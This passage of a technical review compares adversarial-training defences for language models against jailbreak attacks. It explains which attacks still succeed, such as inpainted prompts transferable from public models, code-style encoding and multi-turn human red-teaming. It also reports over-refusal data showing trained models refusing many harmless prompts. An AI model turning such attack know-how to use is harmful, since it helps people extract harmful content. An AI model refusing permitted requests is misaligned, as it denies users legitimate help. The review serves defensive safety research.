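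The table shows no evidence that perturbing hidden layers protects better than perturbing embeddings. CAT matched or slightly outperformed LAT against all five attacks, but the gap was at most six requests out of 100 and could be chance. MixAT had earlier reported that LAT was far more resistant to PAIR than CAT was. That advantage is absent here, perhaps because Hu and colleagues tuned their version of CAT but used the LAT model unchanged.

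### Why PAIR has several success rates

PAIR succeeded on 3.3% of requests when Sheshadri and colleagues tested their LAT-trained Llama 3. Li and colleagues later measured 5.8% for a LAT-trained Llama 3, and Hu and colleagues measured 15% for the released model. The ReFAT paper reported 20.7%. PAIR's success rate depends on how researchers set up and score the attack, so it can vary between tests of the released model even though the model's parameters are fixed.

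The gap between 3.3% and 15% seems to come mostly from the tests, because PAIR also succeeded more often in the later test against the model without LAT. Its success rate against that model was 8.9% in the developers' test and 30% in the later one. Relative to those baselines, LAT cut PAIR's success rate by 63% in the first test and by half in the second, so the two studies differ much less in LAT's measured benefit than in PAIR's success rate.

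The judge alone could account for a gap this large, since switching to HarmBench's judge raised PAIR's success rate against the untrained model from 8.9% to 54.0%. Both teams used the StrongREJECT judge, but perhaps not the same version. Li and colleagues had the strictest rule, counting an automated attack as successful only if GPT-4o and a human reviewer both found the answer harmful. GPT-4o often flagged answers that addressed only part of the request or were unrelated to it, so the human check probably removed many false successes.

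The number of attempts also affects the success rate. Hu and colleagues ran PAIR for 20 rounds, tried every prompt it produced on the model, and counted the attack as successful if any prompt worked. With that many attempts, a 0.8% chance of success per prompt gives a 15% success rate if the chances are independent. They also wrote the prompts with Gemma 3 12B, which came out after the LAT paper and may produce better rewordings than earlier models.

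Some of the gap may be chance. With 15 successes in 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 23%. The developers' 3.3% is an average over three training runs, whereas Hu and colleagues tested a single released model. These figures don't show how much each difference contributed, but rates from different papers can't be compared as if only the defence had changed.

### Prompts written backwards from the answer

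On Llama, inpainting still succeeded on most requests against each of the four defences. LAT lowered its success rate only from 98% to 94%, and the attack succeeded on 77% of requests after MixAT, the most resistant of the four. Results were similar on Qwen 2.5 14B, where the success rate fell from 99% before training to 92% after CAT and 75% after MixAT.

Inpainting's greater success against the LAT model must come largely from the prompts themselves, not just the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues used a set of 1,024 inpainting prompts, many more than PAIR's 20 rounds produced, but best-of-N and direct sampling also had 1,000 attempts per request and almost never succeeded against that model. Scrambled copies of a blunt request are still recognisably that request, while an inpainted prompt may word it quite differently.

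Inpainting prompts can also work on models they weren't made for. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues took attacks developed against the undefended Llama 3 and tried them on five other models, including the LAT model and the one with circuit breaking. Inpainting prompts transferred much better than GCG suffixes or best-of-N variants. An attacker could therefore prepare them on a public model and use them against a defended one without access to its parameters.

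The 94% figure may still overstate the danger. An adversarially trained model mostly refuses direct requests and their scrambled copies, and judges rarely mistake a plain refusal for a harmful answer. An inpainted prompt may instead get a real answer, perhaps to a milder question on the same topic, and the judge must then decide whether it serves the original request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges are poor at this kind of decision. The gap between inpainting and best-of-N is too large to dismiss as noise, but some of it may arise because responses to inpainted prompts are harder to judge.

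### Code and ciphers

Chen and colleagues compared code-style encoding with six other attacks on three models. The table shows the average StrongREJECT score before and after targeted LAT for five of the seven attacks. The scores of the other two attacks also fell on every model. StrongREJECT scores can't be compared directly with success rates.

| Attack | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
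|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 → 6.9 | 29.8 → 4.5 | 63.3 → 9.7 |
| TAP | 34.3 → 17.7 | 21.2 → 7.8 | 65.5 → 19.3 |
| AutoDAN | 38.8 → 6.9 | 3.0 → 1.1 | 74.7 → 7.4 |
| Translation | 15.8 → 6.4 | 10.0 → 4.2 | 34.5 → 11.3 |
| Code-style encoding | 23.3 → 19.9 | 22.3 → 19.2 | 25.9 → 22.8 |

LAT cut GCG's score by about 85% on each model, but the score for code-style encoding by only 12% to 15%. Encoding was then the most effective of the seven attacks on all three models, although on Mistral it had originally been the least effective. A developer who focused on the strongest attack against Mistral before LAT would have chosen AutoDAN and missed encoding.

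Ordinary safety training seems to make little difference to this attack either. Before LAT, Mistral was far easier than Llama to break with GCG, TAP or AutoDAN, but the two models scored similarly on encoded requests. Because the models differ in more than safety training, this is only weak evidence that LAT failed to fix an existing weakness rather than creating a new one.

ReFAT and DeepRefusal, which train the model with its refusal direction removed, did no better. Their scores for encoded requests ranged from 18.7 to 22.3 across the three models. Chen and colleagues' own defence brought the score below 9 on every model, which suggests that the judge does not simply give encoded exchanges a score of about 20 regardless of how the model responds.

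### Other languages

The evidence on how LAT affects translated attacks appears to conflict. In Chen and colleagues' tests, targeted LAT cut the score of translated attacks by 58% on Llama, 59% on Qwen and 67% on Mistral. They conclude that existing forms of LAT transfer reasonably well to other languages. But MULBERE, a version of targeted LAT that trains on several languages, cut the success rate of multilingual jailbreaks by 71% relative to targeted LAT in English alone. Such a large improvement is surprising if English training already transfers well.

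The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Chen and colleagues compare LAT with no LAT, whereas the 71% reduction is relative to English-only LAT, so it doesn't show how well English training transfers to other languages. Suppose translated attacks succeed on 50% of requests to a model without LAT. If English-only LAT transfers well and lowers this to 20%, a further 71% cut brings it to about 6%. If it transfers badly and lowers the rate only to 45%, the same cut brings it to about 13%.

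If transfer really was worse in one study than in the other, the choice of model is probably not the main reason. Before LAT, the three models that Chen and colleagues tested had scores for translated attacks ranging from 10.0 to 34.5, and LAT cut all three scores by similar proportions. But the models are all of similar size, so a very different model could behave differently.

The choice of languages could matter more. A model is usually trained on a lot of text in languages such as French or Chinese, and it may represent a harmful request in those languages much as it does in English. If so, refusals learned in English have a good chance of carrying over. In a language with little training text, the model may neither recognise the request as harmful nor be able to answer it usefully. A test full of such languages could make English-only training look safe only because the attacks produce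 no useful answers.

How such useless answers count depends on the judge, and in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues on languages such as Zulu and Hmong, phrase matching and content scoring disagreed almost completely. Disagreement that large could hide or create almost any difference between English-only and multilingual training. StrongREJECT also rates content, so it should give a low score to an answer that doesn't refuse but says nothing useful. To settle the matter, researchers would need to test both kinds of LAT, and the model without LAT, in the same languages with the same judge, and have speakers of those languages check the answers.

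### Conversations with people

The largest gap between automated tests and human attackers comes from a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who gave experienced testers a chat window and 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. A tester had up to 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages, but could not see the model's internals or write the opening of its reply. If the attempt only partly succeeded or a reviewer rejected it, another tester started from scratch.

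Human attackers broke the LAT-trained Llama 3 on 75.4% of the requests. Six automated attacks together succeeded on 10.0% of the same requests, and the best of them, PAIR, succeeded on 5.8%. The gap of 65.4 percentage points between people and the combined automated attacks was the largest among the three defences that Li and colleagues tested with both. The automated results were also a poor guide to which defence would hold up better against people. Automated attacks broke circuit breaking on 8.3% of requests, close to the rate for LAT, but people broke it on only 51.7%.

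False positives are unlikely to explain the 75.4% success rate. An attempt counted as a success only if the tester who made it, a separate reviewer, and finally GPT-4o all judged the answer harmful. Against the LAT model, GPT-4o rejected about 11% of the successes that the two people had approved. Without that filter, the rate would have been about 85%.

How much of the gap comes from conversation itself is harder to determine. About 92% of the successful attacks across the four defended models took more than one message, but the testers also had more time, experience and freedom to change their approach than the automated attacks did. Since the testers had no reason to finish in one message, the 92% doesn't show how many requests *needed* a conversation. Li and colleagues suggest limiting human testers to a single message, which would help separate the effect of conversation from that of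 the testers' other advantages.

A fixed list of attacks can mislead, as the testers' comments show. One tester found that a method that had often worked on another defended model was nearly useless against LAT, but then found a different method that worked very well. An automated test using only the first method would have made LAT look strong.

The study does not show how much LAT helped against human attackers, because all four models it compared had some added defence. One tester called the LAT model stronger than most they had worked with, while another found it only marginally harder to break than the ordinary Llama 3. Successful attacks on the LAT model took 17.3 minutes on average, compared with 12.6 to 16.5 minutes on the other three. The extra time may deter casual users but is only a small obstacle to a determined attacker.

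These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and attackers who worked by hand. The 2026 tests by Hu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues do not update them, because every attack in those tests put the harmful request in a single prompt. A model can refuse a thousand scrambled copies of a request, as the LAT model did, and still comply when a person pursues the same aim over several messages.

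## Two explanations of the remaining gaps

Inpainting and code-style encoding still succeed against adversarially trained models that resist many other attacks. Two papers from 2026 try to explain why. Hu and colleagues argue that training covers too few kinds of prompt, while Chen and colleagues argue that it draws too few kinds of harmful answer from the model. Each group built a training method on its explanation, and the main evidence for each explanation is how well that method performs.

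### Too few kinds of prompt

Developers want a model to be robust on every request it might receive, but they can train only on a sample. Let $\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)$ be the loss on a prompt $x$ after the adversary has applied the worst permitted perturbation. Hu and colleagues distinguish the average of this loss over natural language, with distribution $q$, from its average over $n$ training examples:

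$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta)\big],\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_{\text{rob}}(x_i,y_i;\theta).$$

Training lowers $\mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}$ in the hope that $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ will follow, but it may not, for two reasons. First, the adversary may be too weak. If the training data contain the request "Write a phishing email from a bank", the gradient search may miss a permitted perturbation of that request that would make the model comply. Second, the dataset may be too narrow. If a user asks how scammers *used to* word such emails and no permitted perturbation can reach this question, even a perfect adversary would miss it. Hu and colleagues think that researchers have concentrated on the adversary and neglected the dataset.

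They divide jailbreaks along similar lines, into data-specific and model-specific prompts. A data-specific prompt, such as a harmful question in the past tense, tends to occur with harmful answers in natural language. A model-specific prompt, such as a GCG suffix, has little connection with harmful answers in ordinary text but elicits them from a particular model. Because different models learn from much of the same text, data-specific prompts should work on many of them. The transfer tests fit this prediction, since inpainting prompts developed against the undefended Llama worked on other models far more often than GCG suffixes did.

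The formal definition is less tidy. It ranks prompts by $\tilde q(x)$, the probability of $x$ among all exchanges that contain a harmful answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$\tilde q(x)=\frac{q(x)\,\Pr(\text{harmful answer}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{harmful answer})},$$

so a prompt can rank highly because it usually leads to harm or merely because it is common. A prompt that makes up one in 1,000 of all prompts and gets a harmful answer 1% of the time ranks ten times higher than one that makes up one in a million and always gets a harmful answer. An attacker would prefer the rare one.

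Shared training data also doesn't guarantee shared weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models trained on the same data recipe and finds that they are vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a prompt transfers between models rather than infer it from the training data.

### Writing prompts backwards, then perturbing them

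The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is distributional adversarial training (DAT). It widens the dataset and keeps CAT's adversary:

1. Take the harmful requests in HarmBench's training set, each with a harmful answer that begins by agreeing.
2. Keep the answer and leave the request blank. Have LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, fill in the blank 1,000 times for each answer.
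3. Try every resulting prompt on the model that is to be trained, score the outcomes with StrongREJECT and keep the 16 most effective prompts per request. This leaves 1,600 prompts.
4. During training, perturb the embeddings of these prompts to make the harmful answer more likely. The adversary takes 20 gradient steps for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen 2.5 14B.
5. Update the model with CAT's toward and away losses, plus a divergence penalty that limits the change in ordinary answers.

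The 1,600 prompts stay fixed during training, while the perturbations adapt to the model as it changes. In the MixAT experiments, training on attacks prepared in advance protected a model less well than training on attacks renewed along the way, so DAT might also benefit from repeating steps 2 and 3.

A narrow dataset and a weak adversary are also harder to tell apart here than in the theory. Since the perturbation has no effective bound, the adversary could in principle turn the embeddings of a plain request into those of any other prompt of the same length, including the past-tense question. If it never does, that is because 20 gradient steps toward one harmful answer lead to other embeddings. CAT's weakness to inpainting could then count as a failure of the adversary as much as of the dataset.

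### What the fidelity bound assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that training on generated prompts can stand in for training on natural ones if the generator is good enough. Suppose that the robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Suppose also that, averaged over harmful answers, the generated prompts differ from the natural ones by a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Then

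$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ is the average robust loss on generated prompts. The proof takes one harmful answer at a time. Swapping natural prompts for generated ones can change the average of a quantity between $-M$ and $M$ by at most $2M$ times the distance between the two distributions, and averaging over answers gives the result.

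With $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 1. With $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is 10, the whole range of the loss, so it is uninformative. Hu and colleagues do not estimate $\varepsilon$, which could be large because small differences in the choice of each token accumulate over a prompt.

Their experiments also depart from the assumptions. DAT's loss lacks the floor under CAT's away loss, so it can fall without limit and no $M$ exists. Step 3 discards 98.4% of the generated prompts, so the model trains on a different distribution from the one in the theorem.

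Even if the assumptions held, the bound would limit the error in an average, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. If a model fails on one natural prompt in 1,000, its average risk is low, but an attacker who draws 1,024 prompts independently has a 64% chance of finding one that works.

The theorem's bound also doesn't cover a poor choice of harmful answers, because both risks average over the same distribution of answers. It does cover a poor choice of prompts for those answers.

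### DAT's results and ablations

DAT combines two components, and Hu and colleagues also trained models with each one alone. The table shows how many times out of 100 requests each attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct, 1,000 samples | Inpainting | Best-of-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations only (CAT) | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Generated prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
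| Both (DAT) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

DAT's best-of-all rate of 36% is less than half that of MixAT, the next best defence at 77%. On Qwen 2.5 14B, DAT reduced the rate to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT. Neither generated prompts nor perturbations were enough alone. Best-of-N still succeeded on 88 requests against a model trained on generated prompts without perturbations, and inpainting succeeded on 88 against one trained with perturbations but no generated prompts.

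However, inpainting is not a held-out attack family for DAT, because DAT's training prompts were generated with the same technique. The test requests came from a different benchmark, so the result shows that protection carries over to new requests, but it doesn't show that it carries over to new kinds of attack. DAT's lead depends on the inpainting column. Without inpainting, the best-of-all rate can't be lower than the rate of the strongest remaining attack or higher than the sum of the remaining rates. On Llama, that puts it between 8% and 18% for DAT, between 13% and 17% for CAT and between 4% and 10% for MixAT. On Qwen, it is between 5% and 8% for DAT, between 14% and 34% for CAT and between 5% and 7% for MixAT. So DAT may improve on CAT against the other four attacks, at least on Qwen, but it shows no advantage there over MixAT, whose training included some related attacks.

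The choice of attacks can thus determine which defence looks best. *MixAT* reports a best-of-all rate below 20% against its own set of attacks, which did not include inpainting.

Hu and colleagues varied the number of generated prompts per request to test whether wider coverage helps. Inpainting succeeded on 54% of requests when the model trained on one prompt per request, and on 22% when it trained on 16. The main DAT model also trained on 16 prompts per request, but inpainting succeeded against it on 32%. The models in the ablation answered slightly fewer harmless borderline requests than the main model, so greater caution may explain part of the difference between 22% and 32%.

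Hu and colleagues see the fall from 54% to 22% as support for their theory. It shows that more varied inpainting prompts protect better against inpainting, but they report no other attack in this ablation, so it doesn't show that the model came closer to covering natural language as a whole. Prompt quality also mattered, since one effective prompt per request protected slightly better than 16 ineffective ones. Comparing the one effective prompt with 16 randomly sampled ones would have been more informative, because under the theorem, prompts should be sampled from the generator without selecting the strongest attacks.

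Translation is a better test, since Hu and colleagues name it as a typical failure caused by narrow training data. Chen and colleagues trained their own version of DAT and found that it did only slightly better than targeted LAT against translated requests. The average StrongREJECT scores, from 0 to 100, were 6.0 for DAT and 6.4 for LAT on Qwen 2.5 7B, 4.1 and 4.2 on Llama 3 8B, and 9.9 and 11.3 on Mistral 7B. These results weakly support the claim that DAT closes the gap in general, though a rival group's version may not show the method at its best.

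### Giving more weight to hard examples

Perhaps the training data already contain the prompts a model needs, but training pays them too little attention. CAT, CAPO and MixAT minimise an average loss, in which a few prompts that still break the model can get lost among many that no longer do. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace this average with the worst reweighting of the training examples within a limit. If $P_n$ gives every example the same weight and $Q$ is another set of weights, their method, WARDEN, solves

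$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n)\le\epsilon}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\mathcal{L}_\theta]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_n)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the ordinary adversarial loss on an example, $\epsilon$ limits how unequal the weights may become, and $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable. The adversary and the loss on harmless data stay the same. Zhang and colleagues show that the inner maximum equals

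$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\ln\mathbb{E}_{P_n}\big[e^{\mathcal{L}_\theta/(\lambda+\kappa)}\big]\Big\},$$

which a program can solve quickly because only the single number $\lambda$ is unknown. Each example then gets a weight proportional to $e^{\mathcal{L}_\theta/(\lambda+\kappa)}$.

Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Ordinary training gives each a weight of 25%. With $\lambda+\kappa=4.3$, the example with a loss of 5 gets 46% and the others get 18% each. These weights are as uneven as a limit of $\epsilon=0.1$ allows, and that limit worked best in an ablation on Mistral 7B. Larger limits made the model less robust, probably because a handful of examples then dominated the training.

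The gains were largest where attacks had succeeded most often against the original method. The attack success rate, averaged over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, fell from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO on Mistral 7B, from 10.0% to 5.6% for CAT on the same model, and from 3.1% to 1.3% for MixAT on Llama 3 8B. With only 40 requests, the MixAT drop amounts to three fewer successes for GCG and no change for the other three attack types. For CAPO on Zephyr 7B, the rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model also stopped answering about half of the simple harmless queries, so some of that gain probably comes from refusing more requests of every kind.

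The weighting has to adapt during training. When Zhang and colleagues held $\lambda$ at 5, the success rate on Mistral was 53.6%, worse than for CAPO without reweighting. Learning $\lambda$ gradually gave 36.9%, and solving for it at every step gave the 20.6%.

WARDEN can reweight the examples in a dataset but can't add new ones. A prompt absent from the training data has zero weight in $P_n$, so any $Q$ that gave it weight would have infinite divergence from $P_n$, which the limit on divergence rules out. Zhang and colleagues caution that reweighting does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks. Their tests did not include inpainting, translation or encoding, so they don't show whether underweighted examples account for any of the gaps on those attacks.

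### Too few kinds of harmful behaviour

Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to the narrow range of harmful answers that training covers. A targeted adversary pushes the model toward one fixed answer, usually plain prose that begins by agreeing. Methods that remove the refusal direction have no target answer, but Chen and colleagues argue that these methods also mostly produce direct compliance. Real jailbreaks can also produce role-play, program code, hypothetical scenarios and answers in other languages. DAT varies the prompts but still trains against fixed answers, so by this account it misses the same behaviours.

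Their method, target-free latent adversarial training, borrows an idea from Mack and Turner's *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024). A small change in an early layer that causes a large change in a later one has probably altered the model's behaviour in a meaningful way. A program can search for such changes without knowing in advance what behaviour they will produce.

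In the main experiments, the adversary has 64 directions, $v_1,\dots,v_{64}$, each a vector of length 1. It adds $\lambda v_k$ to the activations at layer 10, at every token, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with WARDEN's.) It then measures how much the activations at layer 20 have moved and averages this shift over eight harmful requests:

$$c_k=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h^{(20)}(x;v_k)-h^{(20)}(x)\big].$$

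Averaging favours directions that move different requests in a similar way. If a direction moves one request by $(3,0)$ and another by $(-3,0)$, the average shift is zero. The 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the adversary adjusts the directions for ten steps to maximise the nuclear norm of $C$, $\|C\|_*$, the sum of its singular values.

With only two directions and two-number activations, the nuclear norm works like this:

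| Average shifts | Singular values | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (3, 0) | 4.24 and 0 | 4.24 |
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| (5, 0) and (5, 0) | 7.07 and 0 | 7.07 |

In the first two rows, every shift has length 3, but the norm is higher when the shifts point in different directions. The third row shows that the norm also increases with the strength of the shifts, and that two strong identical shifts can produce a higher norm than two weaker distinct ones.

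Chen and colleagues show why the optimisation tends not to produce identical shifts. A small step that raises the norm as fast as possible adds the same amount to every nonzero singular value, so the smaller ones grow proportionally more. For example, if singular values of 4 and 1 become 5 and 2, the effective rank, defined as $(\sum\sigma_i)^2/\sum\sigma_i^2$, rises from 1.47 to 1.69. It would be 2 if the two values were equal. This result applies when a program can change $C$ directly. The actual adversary can change only the directions at layer 10, so the spread may also shrink.

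After these ten steps, the model trains for 20 steps to refuse the harmful requests under all the directions. It also trains to stay close to the original model's answers on harmless requests, again with the directions applied. The training uses no harmful answers and has no away loss.

### Are the directions really different behaviours?

The nuclear norm does not measure harm or meaning. The forum post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) illustrates the problem with many mutually perpendicular directions that made a model do nearly the same thing. Chen and colleagues measure the shifts at a deeper layer, which may help, but perpendicular shifts there could still lead to similar answers.

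They therefore examine the answers themselves using semantic entropy. For one request, they collect the answers under all directions, group those with similar meanings, and compute

$$H=-\sum_m p_m\ln p_m,$$

where $p_m$ is the share of answers in group $m$. If all 64 answers mean the same thing, $H=0$. If they fall into four equal groups, $H=\ln 4\approx1.39$.

In one run of the search, the 64 random starting directions had an effective rank of 55.4, but only 17% of the answers were harmful by the threshold used. After nine updates, the effective rank had fallen to 42.3, but 67% of the answers were harmful, and the entropy among harmful answers had risen from 0.07 to 0.70. So the search mainly turned harmless directions into harmful ones, and the harmful answers became more varied as a result.

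An entropy of 0.70 is almost exactly that of two equally common meanings, assuming the usual natural logarithm. That is more variety than a single target provides, but far less than one would expect from the number of directions. Across requests, Chen and colleagues identify directions that favour code, role-play, other languages and direct compliance. They group answers using another model's embeddings, which might separate two answers that give the same harmful instructions, one in prose and the other in code. This may be an advantage for them, since they want to cover different forms of answer.

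### Results of target-free training

The table compares the average StrongREJECT scores after DAT with those after target-free training. Lower scores are better.

| Attack | Qwen 2.5 7B: DAT | Target-free | Llama 3 8B: DAT | Target-free | Mistral 7B: DAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.01 | 1.32 | 3.33 | 2.15 | 7.94 | 3.15 |
| TAP | 12.65 | 11.57 | 7.67 | 6.28 | 14.08 | 11.24 |
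| AutoDAN | 6.61 | 2.18 | 1.32 | 0.11 | 6.21 | 0.30 |
| GPTFuzz | 6.71 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.67 | 9.11 | 3.98 |
| Few-shot | 5.57 | 1.67 | 6.84 | 7.48 | 7.96 | 3.24 |
| Translation | 6.03 | 3.66 | 4.12 | 3.45 | 9.87 | 6.20 |
| Code-style encoding | 19.42 | 6.33 | 18.96 | 8.32 | 21.41 | 8.88 |

The largest gain is on code-style encoding, which earlier methods had barely affected. The attack's score on Qwen fell from 23.34 before training to 6.33 after. The behaviour explanation predicts this gain, because the training contained no encoded prompts but some of the adversary's directions had made the model answer in code. The method did much less against TAP, which rewords a request. On Qwen, TAP became by far the strongest of the seven attacks.

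None of the seven attack families was used in training, but they may have been used to choose the settings. Chen and colleagues varied the number of directions, the strength and the number of requests per batch, and measured jailbreak scores on Qwen each time. The settings in the main Qwen experiment are close to the best ones in that analysis. If Chen and colleagues chose those settings using the same attacks, the results are somewhat optimistic. A strength of 15 worked best in the analysis. At higher strengths, the adversary's answers became more varied but less harmful, so higher entropy doesn't always mean a better adversary.

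An ablation on Qwen compared training with no adversary, with one direction optimised toward a fixed target, with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions, and with all 512. Training without an adversary fitted the refusals fastest but left the model most vulnerable to jailbreaks. The single direction helped somewhat. The 64 dissimilar directions helped much more and did as well as all 512.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the directions matters, not their number. Their result does show that going from 64 directions to 512 adds little, but going from one to 64 changes the number, the diversity and the adversary's objective at once. To separate number from diversity, they would also need to train with 64 similar directions. If that model were just as robust, number would be a better explanation than diversity. Training with 64 directions aimed at different harmful answers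 would show whether dropping the target matters.

The group had measured coverage more directly a few months earlier in *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used a similar search to train a defence that corrects activations while the model is in use. For each of six attack families, they found the ten main directions in which the activations of real jailbreaks vary, then calculated what share of a simulated activation's squared length lay along them. For an activation of (3, 4) and a family that varies only along the first axis, the share is 9/25, or 36%. An adversary that aimed for a fixed opening such as "sure, here is the step" ended up covering only a few families well. The target-free adversary covered all six increasingly well as training went on, and attack scores fell as its coverage rose. The measure uses only the 20 simulated activations that fit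 each family best, so it can be high even if most simulated activations resemble no real attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues say that the measure does not prove a causal link.

The two papers also report different scores for targeted LAT. On Mistral, its TAP score is 8.27 in the earlier paper and 19.27 in the later one, although the untrained model's score is 65.49 in both. Several other scores differ by whole numbers, such as 1.40 and 7.40 for AutoDAN on Mistral. Separate runs would rarely produce such differences, so at least one table may contain errors. If the earlier figures are right, targeted LAT does better than target-free training against TAP on both Mistral and Qwen. The most important result, on code-style encoding, appears only in the later paper, so it still needs an independent check.

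### How to tell the explanations apart

The two explanations are compatible. The probability of a prompt and a harmful answer occurring together is

$$\tilde q(x,y)=\tilde q(y)\,\tilde q(x\mid y).$$

Hu and colleagues try to improve $\tilde q(x\mid y)$, the range of prompts for a given answer, and Chen and colleagues are in effect concerned with $\tilde q(y)$, the range of answers. Training can fall short on either. If training answers differ from real harmful answers by a total variation distance of $\eta$, the argument that proves the fidelity bound gives a limit of $2M(\varepsilon+\eta)$. If 30% of real harmful answers are in code and none of the training answers are, $\eta$ is at least 0.3, and improving the prompt generator cannot reduce it.

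Inpainting is the best evidence for the prompt explanation. It starts from the familiar kind of harmful answer and changes only the prompt, yet it breaks models trained against such answers. Code-style encoding is more ambiguous, because it changes both the prompt and the form of the answer. Target-free training helps against it without any new prompts, which favours the behaviour explanation. DAT's failure against code-style encoding is still compatible with the prompt explanation, because a generator that starts from answers in plain prose is unlikely to write encoded prompts.

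*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that neither kind of coverage is essential. It applies latent adversarial training to 66 statements about personality traits and no harmful requests, on the theory that a model that learns general traits will generalise better to unseen harms. Testing this method against the same attacks as DAT and target-free training would show how much a model gains from training on harmful requests.

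To separate the prompt and behaviour explanations, researchers could train four copies of one model on the same requests. Each copy would get a different combination of plain or varied prompts and one harmful answer per request or several in different forms. Researchers would then need tests that change the prompt or the answer separately. Rewording a harmful question in the past tense changes the prompt but not the usual form of the answer, while plainly asking for the answer as a computer program mostly changes the answer.

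| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Varied prompts help on both tests, and varied answers add little | Too few kinds of prompt |
| Varied answers help on both tests, and varied prompts add little | Too few kinds of harmful behaviour |
| Varied prompts help only with rewording, and varied answers only with unusual forms | Both, as separate problems |

The published scores fit the last row somewhat better, because DAT does best against reworded prompts and target-free training does best against encoded ones. But no study has tested target-free training against inpainting, or either method against human attackers in a multi-turn conversation. Researchers could make the fourth copy with existing tools by collecting the varied harmful answers that the target-free directions produce and having a diffusion model write prompts for each of them.

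## Costs in refused harmless requests, capability and compute

Training a model to resist jailbreaks usually makes it refuse more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues measured this with OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The table gives the share of these prompts that each model refused.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.97% | 5.58% | 1.21% |
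| Targeted LAT | 38.44% | 21.51% | 4.67% |
| DeepRefusal | 32.33% | 18.09% | 3.92% |
| ReFAT | 29.87% | 16.72% | 3.63% |
| DAT | 27.43% | 15.35% | 3.33% |
| Target-free training | 19.52% | 12.48% | 4.15% |

Targeted LAT has the highest refusal rate on all three models. But each of the four older methods multiplies the untrained model's rate by nearly the same factor on every model. For Targeted LAT, the factor is 3.86 on Llama, 3.85 on Qwen and 3.86 on Mistral. For the other three, it is the same on all three models: 3.00 for ReFAT, 3.24 for DeepRefusal and 2.75 for DAT. Separate measurements would hardly ever agree so closely, and the paper doesn't explain the pattern, so these rates need an independent check.

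Two other groups also found a large increase in refusals on Llama 3 8B. In tests by Yi and colleagues on 130 OR-Bench prompts, the original model refused 10.0%, compared with 18.6% after plain refusal training, 37.2% after untargeted LAT and 44.6% after targeted LAT. Most of the increase therefore came with the perturbations. On Mistral, though, plain refusal training raised the rate from 22.5% to 49.2%, slightly more than ReFAT did (45.7%), so fine-tuning without an adversary doesn't always lead to fewer refusals.

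Hu and colleagues tested the models on XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous. Llama 3 answered 66.0% of them before adversarial training, and the LAT model answered 44.4%. CAT, MixAT and DAT scored within about two percentage points of the LAT model, so perturbing embeddings instead of hidden layers hardly reduced refusals of harmless prompts.

### Why the first tests found almost no cost

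Sheshadri and colleagues reported very different results on their own set of harmless requests. Llama 3 complied with 100% of them before training and 99.8% after the full method, while Llama 2's compliance fell from 97.6% to 96.2%.

Both results can be right, because the requests in the first set imitate only the style of harmful ones. "Write a tutorial on building a birdhouse" is phrased like a request for bomb-making instructions but has none of the alarming words that XSTest prompts contain in harmless contexts. Before adversarial training, Llama 3 answered every request in the first set but only two-thirds of those in XSTest, which shows how much harder XSTest is.

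Adversarial training makes a model refuse a wider range of requests. Among harmless requests, it begins by refusing those closest to harmful ones, as the earlier toy model with one activation did. In real models, Yi and colleagues found that the activations of borderline harmless prompts lay among those of ordinary harmless prompts before training, and between the harmless and harmful groups afterwards. Testing only ordinary requests would not reveal that shift.

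Scoring may also hide some refusals. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for refusal phrases, which can miss the indirect refusals that Yi and colleagues had a language model count. Refusal rates can differ widely even between two samples from OR-Bench. The untrained Mistral refused 1.21% of prompts in one study and 22.5% in the other.

*Latent Personality Alignment* reports the most extreme result. A LAT-trained model refused 99.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a difficult part of the benchmark. The paper gives no refusal rate for the model before LAT, so we can't tell how many of those refusals LAT caused.

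### Practice on the test's own kind of prompt

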